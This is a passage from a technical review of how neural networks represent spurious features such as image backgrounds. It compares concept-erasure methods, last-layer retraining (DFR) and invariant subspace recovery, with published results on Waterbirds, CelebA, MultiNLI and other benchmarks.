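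Pooling the two environments hides the second direction. If they contribute equally, the pooled covariance with the background is again a single vector, with twice as much weight on the texture neurons as on the colour neurons. Projecting it out makes the background unpredictable in the pooled data. But within each environment, a new linear classifier can still identify the background 62% of the time, down from 84% and 76%. The remaining shifts in the two environments are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the data are pooled.

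### Why iterative nullspace projection gives larger counts

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier way to erase an attribute. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Project the representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero.
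3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

With a binary attribute, each round of INLP removes one direction, so the number of rounds is easily mistaken for a dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings (vectors that represent words) and concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of directions span the gender subspace. But they had chosen their male-biased and female-biased words by position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Many other directions correlate with that one, and INLP removes them in turn. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference in means erased gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The same gap appears with attributes that have more values. In an experiment by Belrose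 and colleagues on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360.

INLP can take extra rounds because a classifier's weights need not point along the difference in means. For example, two features might have variance 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5, with an attribute that raises the mean of the first by 2 but doesn't change the second. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1), because the second feature helps cancel noise in the first, and its accuracy is 88%. INLP removes that direction, but the attribute still shifts the mean along the remaining direction, (1, 2), and a new classifier reaches 65%. The second round removes this direction too, so neither feature remains. Removing only the first feature would have erased the attribute in one step and left the second intact.

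If the researcher first transforms the two features so that their noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance, INLP needs only one round, because the best classifier's weights then point along the difference in means. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes this point in general, with a case in which the same rank-one concept has a count of one or two depending on a linear change of coordinates. Such a change neither adds nor removes information that a linear classifier could use, so the count can't be a property of the information alone.

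Estimation error also raises the count. Suppose a researcher estimates the background direction of the 100-neuron network from 50 images with water and 50 without. The noise in the estimate is then about as long as the true shift, and projecting out the estimated direction leaves enough of the shift for 76% accuracy. A second round would still have much to remove, even though the true rank is one. The same 2026 paper reports this effect in its calibration test, where a concept of known rank one remained substantially accessible after an edit estimated from a sample.

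### Neural collapse

Low rank can also come from the training of the network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically every training image correctly. They tested three families of image networks on seven datasets and found four changes in the last layer, which they call neural collapse:

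- The representations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two.
- The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the centred class means of any network sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. During neural collapse, the other variation in the training representations shrinks to zero. A fully collapsed network therefore has a nine-dimensional representation with ten classes and a one-dimensional representation with two, however many spurious features the data contain.

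Full collapse on Waterbirds would make the measured background direction meaningless. A waterbird would have the same representation on land and on water, so v would be zero and the measured direction would be 0.84u. It would have rank one, as the reply predicts, but erasing it would erase the difference between landbirds and waterbirds.

Training on standard benchmarks probably stops before variation within classes collapses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured this variation while training ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. It found no strong sign of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and where collapse did occur, it came later. Collapse on training images also need not extend to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*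 (2022) shows that it didn't for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Dimensions measured on training images after unusually long training may therefore be misleading, and measuring on held-out images is a simple safeguard.

### Decodable, confined to few directions, or used

Three claims about a spurious attribute are easy to run together:

- A linear classifier can read it from the representation.
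- The information about it lies in only a few directions.
- The network's own classifier relies on it.

The evidence for each claim is different. A probe bears only on the first, and its accuracy can mislead. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a background probe that recognized only the bird and guessed its usual background would be right for 95% of the images. Testing the probe on equally common combinations of bird and background would reveal the problem, because its accuracy would drop to 50%.

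Successful linear erasure does not establish the second claim, since information can remain in a form that linear classifiers can't detect. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier classified words as male-biased or female-biased with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. Holstege and colleagues note that a linear last layer can't use such nonlinear information for binary classification. The layer can still be less accurate for one group, because erasure equalizes the groups' means but not their spreads. If waterbirds have an average score 1.64 above the cutoff on both backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 1 on water and 2 on land, the classifier gets 95% of them right on water and 79% on land.

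A probe can read an attribute from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) added ten colours to the small pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST. They set the correlation between colour and label at six levels, from random to complete, and trained five convolutional networks at each. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the colour from the activations that enter the network's final two-layer classifier. The probe could read the colour at every level, even in networks trained with random colours, where colour didn't help predict the label. By the covariance measure, colour could take up to nine directions in such a network.

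A second probe used the derivatives of the classifier's outputs with respect to those activations, summed over the outputs. It could recover the colour only to the extent that colour was relevant to the label, which suggests that the networks with random colours contained the colour information without using it. This evidence about use is indirect, because Walker and colleagues did not change the colour of an image to see whether the prediction changed. They also use "spurious" in an unusual sense, for a feature that the network extracts but does not use, whereas a spurious correlation does harm when the classifier uses it.

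Walker and colleagues also offer a lemma that linear separation at some layer is necessary but not sufficient for a network to use a feature. It is not sufficient because a later layer can have zero weights on the separating direction. The proof of necessity assumes that some neuron responds to inputs with one characteristic and never to the others, which seems too strict for real networks. Necessity can fail at a single layer. In vision transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found image patches in the middle layers that influenced the prediction although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the object patches, but replacing their activations had little effect on the prediction.

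The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to intervene on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. It split the probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. Counting the features in a probe would thus give a poor estimate of how many the model uses. Noise makes the estimate worse because, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out, even an unused direction has a small covariance with the target in a finite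 sample.

For a linear last layer, the effect of an attribute on the average score is w·v, but this value applies only to the environment in which v was measured. Suppose the last layer of the 100-neuron network has weight 1 on the texture neurons and −1 on the colour neurons. In the first environment, the background has no effect on the average score because the two halves cancel, even though a probe identifies the background with 84% accuracy. In the black-and-white environment, only the texture neurons respond, so changing the background from land to water shifts the average score by 10, which is one standard deviation.

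## What does retraining only the last layer show?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting (DFR), which replaces only the last, linear layer of a trained network, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. This improvement alone does not show that the spurious information occupies only a few directions.

### How deep feature reweighting works

DFR has five steps:

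1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data. No group labels are necessary.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and compute the representation h(x) of each example in a held-out set with group labels.
3. Draw a balanced subset. It contains every held-out example from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Rescale each of the d features to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a logistic regression with an l1 penalty to the subset.
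5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, coded as y = ±1, step 4 minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

The second term, the l1 penalty, grows with the absolute value of every weight, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues tune only the penalty's strength, λ. They fit the layer on half of the benchmark's validation set, choose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set.

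A balanced subset of Waterbirds has about 500 images, while the representation has 2,048 features. A linear classifier can therefore usually fit the subset perfectly in infinitely many ways, some of which use the background. The penalty helps choose among them. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also helped on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy from about 85% for a single fit to 88.6%.

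### Accuracy before and after retraining

The table gives the main results as percentages. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the group with the highest loss. It needs group labels for every training example, whereas DFR needs them only for the validation set.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
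|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls on all four datasets. A classifier that stops using the spurious feature loses some accuracy on the large groups, which dominate the average. Worst-group accuracy improves least on MultiNLI, and on CivilComments it is still 70% after retraining.

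Worst-group accuracy after retraining depended little on its value before. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight networks on Waterbirds with different settings, and their worst-group accuracies ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR, all eight were between 88.0% and 93.1%.

Retraining more of the network did not help. Reinitializing the last two layers and training them on balanced validation data gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining the last layer alone in that experiment. Accuracy fell to 90.7% for the last block of layers and 35.6% for the whole network, which is unsurprising with so few images.

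### Testing for core features directly

The accuracy after retraining suggests that networks trained with ERM had already learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this without replacing any layer. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

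| Training data | Worst group, original images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The training data for the network in the third row contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% with the background removed. Its own last layer could evidently use the bird, but a conflicting background outweighed it. A network trained to recognize the background, with the bird as a perfectly correlated spurious feature, showed the same pattern, scoring 36.1% on conflicting images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

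Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the network's scores for whole images with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the other two. This is consistent with a last layer that adds up separate contributions, but it concerns only the direction in the representation that the last layer uses, and doesn't show how the rest of the representation is organized.

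The core features in these networks may come largely from pretraining. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and DFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds using those weights without fine-tuning. When the networks were trained on Waterbirds from scratch, it reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is probably too few to learn bird features from scratch. On CelebA, which is far larger, DFR did better after training from scratch (85.0%) than with ImageNet weights alone (73.1%).

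Minority examples seem more useful for fitting the last layer than for training the features. In one variant of DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the first stage, then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data that included them. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 21.7% to 89.0%. It reached only 80.7% when the network had already trained on the minority examples before the last layer was fitted on the same kind of subset. A network represents examples it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the examples it has trained on transfers less well. Removing the minority groups from the first stage also gave better results on MultiNLI and CivilComments, but not on Waterbirds, where accuracy was 89.9% with them removed and 90.2% with them included.

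### Dominoes

The Dominoes datasets test whether a network still learns a difficult core feature when a much simpler feature also predicts the label. The top half of each picture is the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is the core feature, which always determines the label. Depending on the dataset, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on each dataset, with the top half matching the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They then fitted a logistic regression on the frozen representation, using balanced data, to see whether it could recover the core feature.

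With a perfect correlation, every network relied on the digit at the top and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still reached about 99% when the core feature was the handwritten 7 or 9, and it also did well on clothing. At 95% and 99% correlation, a new last layer decoded the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone, including for cars and trucks.

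A retrained last layer can score well even if the rest of the network never learned the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the pictures, which never contain a 7, a coat or a car, and then fitted a new last layer for the core feature. This layer reached 92.5% accuracy for handwritten digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. At 100% correlation, the networks trained on whole pictures beat this control only for handwritten digits. The high score for clothing may therefore come from general-purpose image features, and the retrained layer's accuracy for vehicles was not far above guessing.

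On vehicles, retraining the last layer failed only when the correlation was perfect and the alternative feature was much harder to learn. A perfect correlation may be rare in practice, but a training set contains many correlations and can easily have no exceptions to one of them. Ordinary training then gives the network no reward for learning a harder alternative.

A five-class version of Colored MNIST shows a milder loss. With 99.5% correlation between colour and label, worst-group accuracy was 0% for ERM and 80.4% for DFR. At 100% correlation, DFR reached 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. The network trained with the correlation still represented the core feature, but in a less usable form.

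### Backgrounds and texture in ImageNet networks

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For a task with nine broad classes, they fitted one layer on the original images and another on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. Training on swapped backgrounds reduced sensitivity to the background but did not eliminate it. Changing an image's background left the prediction unchanged 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the layer fitted on the original images.

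Texture was harder to suppress. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Fitting a new last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with textures replaced by those of paintings, raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same data gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. If the texture bias had come only from the last layer's weights, retraining that layer should have removed much more of it.

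### Fitting the last layer with data from the test environment

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had derived the count of d_s + 1 environments for IRM, reached a similar view of representations from a different kind of test in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022). They used real images from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network trains on several environments and is then tested on a new one. They wanted to know whether networks fail in the new environment because the features are bad or because the last layer combines them badly.

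They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments, froze its representation, and then fitted a linear classifier on data from all the environments, including the test environment. They call this "cheating" because the benchmark forbids access to the test environment, though they used different images for fitting and scoring. For comparison, they also trained an entire network on all the environments.

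The linear classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually did about as well as the network trained entirely with access to the test environment, but it fell about 5 points short on a few environments. So the frozen features were good enough for a linear classifier to work in an environment the network had never seen.

Another possible explanation is that a linear classifier can fit almost any task when the representation has thousands of features. To test this, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski repeated the fit on pretrained features that had not been fine-tuned on the training environments. Those features did not reliably give good accuracy, which indicates that fine-tuning had helped. How much fine-tuning matters varies by dataset, as the Waterbirds result with ImageNet weights shows.

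Their experiment shows that a good last layer exists, but not that the training environments contain enough information to find it, because they fit the layer using labelled examples from the test environment. Without such examples, a learner has to work out from the training environments which combinations of features will remain reliable. The count of d_s + 1 applies to this problem. Their proposed method, domain-adjusted regression, needs no labelled test data, but its guarantee holds only if the test environment's variation in new directions is limited.

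### What balanced data contribute

DFR gets its information about the spurious feature from the balanced data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how balanced that data needs to be. They retrained the last layer separately on held-out data with the original proportions, with balanced classes, and with balanced groups. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each, in per cent.

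| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Equally common classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Equally common groups (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The CivilComments scores are not comparable with the 70.1% above, because LaBonte and colleagues merge the eight identities into one attribute, which gives four groups instead of sixteen.

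Balancing the classes needs no group labels, and on average it achieved 94% of the accuracy of DFR, compared with 76% when the classes kept their original proportions. The result on Waterbirds is not very surprising, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the validation set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where the validation set has the same skew as the training set, accuracy with class balancing was 13 points lower than with DFR.

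The network's own behaviour can also partly replace group labels. LaBonte and colleagues picked the held-out examples on which the final network disagreed most with a version saved earlier in training, and fine-tuned the last layer on those. The selected examples included a larger share of the worst group, and accuracy on CelebA rose to 83.9%. The method used class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, but it still needed a small set with group labels to choose its settings.

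One of their findings seemed to show that retraining the last layer helps even when the groups are no better balanced. They split the training data at random, so both parts had the same group imbalance. They trained the network on 95% of the data and then fitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than after training on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

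*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which has two of the same authors, offers an explanation. It first tested whether the benefit came from neural collapse in the training representations combined with gradient descent's tendency towards wide-margin classifiers, but the evidence did not support this. The researchers then held the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM and retraining. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when its held-out data were better balanced than the ERM data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained with ERM at the same ratio, and the correlation between the two was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

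On this account, much of the apparent improvement from retraining came from comparing it with a weak baseline. Some ways of balancing classes degrade ERM on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting a linear layer undoes the damage. Without any class balancing, retraining on data with the original proportions gave no improvement on any of the four datasets. The choice of examples may still matter in some cases, but retraining alone seems to do little to identify a spurious feature. It is mainly a low-compute way to use data in which someone has already weakened the correlation.

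### Why the result does not give the number of directions

In the linear model behind the count of d_s + 1 environments, a perfectly balanced dataset is an environment whose spurious mean μ_e is zero. The best weight on every spurious latent is then zero, so ERM on this one environment finds the ideal classifier regardless of the number of spurious latents.

For example, suppose a representation contains one core feature, equal to the label (±1) plus noise with variance 1, and 1,000 spurious features, each tied to a different attribute. Each attribute matches the label 95% of the time in the training data and 50% of the time in the balanced data, independently of the other attributes and of the core feature. With unlimited balanced data, the retrained layer puts zero weight on all 1,000 spurious features and classifies 84% of inputs correctly. Its accuracy would be the same with only one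 spurious feature.

This is consistent with the theorem, which is about learners that must discover the spurious features by comparing environments. In DFR, whoever builds the balanced set already knows which features are spurious and removes their correlation with the label.

The geometry gives a similarly weak bound on r, the number of spurious directions. Let u be the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird in the representation, and let v_1, …, v_r be the shifts that different backgrounds cause. There are weights w that ignore every v_i but still distinguish the birds exactly when u lies outside the space spanned by the v_i. In a representation with 2,048 features, that space could have as many as 2,047 dimensions and still exclude u. High accuracy also requires that birds of each kind vary little along w, but this is another condition on the core features, not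 on r. Nor does the small size of the balanced set imply that r is small, since l1 penalties are designed for problems with many irrelevant features.

The success of DFR implies that the core features are linearly decodable from the representation, and that much of the fault in the ERM classifier lies in its last-layer weights. DFR does not measure how many directions the spurious information occupies.

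Balanced data also break only the correlations they were balanced for. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds in each background group had a photographer's watermark. A set balanced by bird and background would keep that correlation, and the retrained layer could use it. Balancing bird type across both background and watermark would take eight groups, and balancing it across five binary attributes would take 64, some of which might have no examples.

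### How many neurons does the retrained layer use?

The number of nonzero weights in the retrained layer might look like a substitute for the missing measurement. Kirichenko and colleagues do not report it, although their appendix shows that the l1 penalty improves accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report it in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* for DFR on Waterbirds and on ISIC Skin, a set of images of benign and malignant skin lesions. On average over five runs, 65% of the weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC Skin, which leaves roughly 720 and 80 of the 2,048 neurons in use.

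These figures do not measure the dimension of the core or the spurious information. A neuron can receive zero weight because it responds to the background, responds to nothing relevant, or duplicates another neuron. For two classes, the layer's prediction depends on only one direction of the representation, however many neurons contribute to it.

The figures also depend on the fitting procedure. An l1-penalized fit normally has no more nonzero weights than there are examples, and averaging several fits keeps every neuron that any of them used. The balanced set for ISIC Skin has at most 240 images, about half as many as for Waterbirds, which may partly explain why its last layer is sparser. Sparsity is also not necessary for good results. LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.4% on Waterbirds with an l2 penalty, which shrinks weights but normally sets none to zero.

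Le and colleagues used the zero weights to examine which neurons are kept after retraining. In ISIC Skin, the spurious feature is a coloured patch on the patient's skin, which appears in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. They mapped the image regions that activate each neuron and found that DFR had removed neurons that responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas. Some of the neurons it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. They conclude that the retrained classifier may still rely on the patch.

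A mixed neuron doesn't prove this, because the contributions of several such neurons to the score can cancel out. There are also only a few examples, and Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that findings on one dataset may not generalize.

Their accuracies by group are more informative, but they are hard to interpret.

| ISIC Skin group | ERM (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
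| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

No malignant images had patches, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto them. This hardly affected the original network, which scored 65.0% with the pasted patches and 64.4% without. After retraining, however, images with patches were easier to classify in both classes. A classifier that simply treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches. One possible explanation for the high scores after retraining is that the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the balanced data removed one spurious correlation but introduced another.

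### When the representation mixes or loses core features

Retraining can also fail because ERM has not kept the core features in a usable form. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this depends on which feature predicts the training labels more reliably. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance η_c², and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η_s². At test time, the spurious feature consists of noise alone. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature the weight

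α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious feature the weight 1 − α. The noisier the core feature is in comparison, the less the network uses it.

If the representation is a single number that mixes the two features in these proportions, retraining the last layer can only rescale the mixture. With η_c² = 1 and η_s² = 4, α is 0.8. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the core signal to full strength but leaves a weight of 0.25 on the spurious noise, which adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to an unavoidable squared error of 1. With the variances swapped, α is 0.2, so restoring the core signal requires multiplying by 5. The weight on the spurious noise is then 4, which adds 16 to an unavoidable error of 4. A smaller multiplier may reduce the total error, but only by giving up part of the core signal.

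In both cases, the error is 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the minimum, which gives 1.25 and 5. For two-layer linear networks with less core noise than spurious noise, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining approaches at most this multiple of the minimum. If the core noise is larger, they prove that the error stays above the minimum by an amount that also depends on the learned features. In the example, retraining cannot reach the minimum because core and spurious information share a direction. One spurious direction is enough to cause this, so a low spurious dimension does not prevent it.

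Their experiments compared retraining on ERM features with retraining on the pretrained features from which ERM had started. They added core noise by flipping labels in the training and retraining data, but kept the test labels clean. On a Dominoes dataset with CIFAR-10 pictures as the core feature, ERM training raised accuracy after retraining by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points without flipped labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the 5% noise in the background. On CelebA, the gain only shrank, from 2.5 points to 0.5.

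Even with 10% of labels flipped, retraining the last layer on ERM features gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues define groups by background alone, so this figure is not directly comparable with DFR's 92.9%. Their proposed method, which freezes a quarter of the features before ERM can change them, reached 92.4%. Since the last layer was retrained in both cases, the difference suggests that ERM had weakened useful features.

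Standard Waterbirds is a favourable case by this criterion, because its labels almost always match the bird, while 5% of the backgrounds conflict with the label. The original Colored MNIST is unfavourable, because colour predicts its training labels better than shape does.

Core features might also be present in earlier layers and disappear before the last one. To capture such features, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined the features of all layers, selected the most useful with a penalized linear fit on balanced data, and fitted a final classifier on the selection. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a medical image dataset, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs.

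These gains are modest, and Hameed and colleagues did not measure whether any core feature was missing from the last layer. Most of the features their method selected came from the later layers. When they selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the earlier layers, and they attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers. Counting spurious directions only in the last representation could therefore miss some that a classifier with access to the whole network would use.

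## How far does removing a few directions repair a classifier?

DFR keeps the whole representation and changes only the weights on it. A more direct test of the claim that a network holds spurious information in a few directions is to find and remove those directions, then check whether the classifier handles the rare groups well. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) ran this test on trained networks in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, using ISR, which finds spurious directions by comparing environments. Their paper is the shorter predecessor of the 2023 paper whose theorems appear above.

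### Subspace recovery on trained networks

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network, keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and freeze it.
2. Compute the representations of the training examples and reduce their dimension by principal component analysis.
3. Treat each value of the spurious attribute as an environment (land and water for Waterbirds).
4. Estimate the spurious subspace. ISR-Mean compares the average representation of one class across environments, and ISR-Cov compares the covariance matrices.
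5. Shrink the representations along that subspace and fit a logistic regression on the result.

Shrinking a direction is milder than deleting it, because a classifier can undo the shrinking. If the procedure divides a direction by ten, the classifier can use a weight ten times as large. Shrinking works only because the logistic regression penalizes large weights. With a squared penalty, using the direction as much as before makes the penalty on its weight a hundred times larger.

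All three datasets in this experiment have two environments, so ISR-Mean can find only one direction, and Wang and colleagues set d_s to 1 for ISR-Mean. ISR-Cov can return any number of directions from two environments. Since nobody knows the right number for a trained network, Wang and colleagues tuned d_s for ISR-Cov, but they do not report the values they chose.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs. Reweighting gives examples from rare groups more weight during training.

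| Dataset | How the network was trained | Original last layer | ISR-Mean (one direction) | ISR-Cov (tuned number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
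| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

Suppressing a single direction helps the ERM networks but doesn't repair them. Wang and colleagues trained ERM and Group DRO networks with the same code and data, so Group DRO can serve as a reference point. ISR-Mean closes 47% of the gap between the two networks on Waterbirds, 53% on MultiNLI and 22% on CelebA. ISR-Cov closes 70% on Waterbirds, 66% on MultiNLI and 80% on CelebA.

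DFR's published scores are higher than ISR-Cov's on the two image datasets and about the same on MultiNLI, but this comparison is less informative. The ERM network behind DFR's Waterbirds score started 12 points above the one used here. DFR also uses balanced held-out data, while ISR uses the training examples, which still contain the correlation and which the network has already learned to classify.

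### Is one direction too few?

ISR-Cov beats ISR-Mean by 6 points on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA when the network comes from ERM. It is tempting to read this as proof that the spurious information takes up more than one direction. (On MultiNLI the difference is 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs.)

Noise in the estimated direction does not seem to explain the gap on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with background labels for a random 10% of the training images. That leaves about six waterbirds on land, or 18 landbirds on water, to estimate one of the two averages. Yet ISR-Mean reached 73.4%, only 2.7 points less than with all the labels. If a poorly estimated direction had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have dropped much more.

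The two versions of ISR also differ in which directions they find. When each environment contains only one type of background, the shift from land to water moves the average representation but leaves both covariance matrices unchanged, because each matrix measures variation around its own environment's average. ISR-Cov finds directions in which the spread of a class differs between land and water. Suppose water raises the mean of one feature by 2 without changing its variance, and triples the variance of another without changing its mean. ISR-Mean would find the first feature and ISR-Cov the second, and each would report one direction.

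In a ResNet-50, a feature's mean and variance probably change together. The final features can't be negative, so a neuron that responds to water will be near zero on land, and both higher and more variable on water. ISR-Cov could then pick up several such neurons at once, which would explain its advantage on ERM image networks. This is a guess, as the experiment did not examine the mechanism.

ISR-Cov's advantage also disappears in other networks. In networks trained with reweighting or Group DRO, ISR-Mean did slightly better than ISR-Cov on CelebA, and the two were within a point of each other on Waterbirds. ISR-Mean also did better when Wang and colleagues used CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, without fine-tuning it on Waterbirds. An ordinary linear probe on CLIP's frozen features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov reached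 55.8%, even though it could use more directions. With reweighted examples, the probe scored 82.5%, ISR-Mean 85.1% and ISR-Cov 83.3%.

The CLIP experiment is also better controlled than the main one, because its baseline is a newly fitted linear layer. In the main table the baseline is the network's original last layer, so part of the change could come from refitting. The effect of refitting is probably small, since retraining the last layer on data with the original proportions gave no improvement in the previous section's experiments. In the CLIP experiment, suppressing one direction gained 19 points, and reweighting the examples without suppressing anything gained 30.

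So the gap on ERM networks is weak evidence that one direction is too few. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had kept the method fixed and plotted accuracy against d_s.

### A case where the right number is known

Simulated data that follow the theory show what such a plot looks like. In their longer paper, Wang and colleagues generated regression problems with five core features and between three and six spurious ones, then applied a version of ISR-Mean for regression. When there were too few environments to find the whole spurious subspace, removing the part it could find gave a lower error than ERM or IRM, but a higher one than an oracle trained on data without the correlation. ISR matched the oracle at about d_s + 1 environments, such as four environments for three spurious features.

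Removing only some of the spurious directions therefore partly repairs the classifier, at least in this linear setting. When there are too few environments to find all the spurious directions, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only those that visibly vary between the environments. The classifier can still use the spurious directions that remain in the representation.

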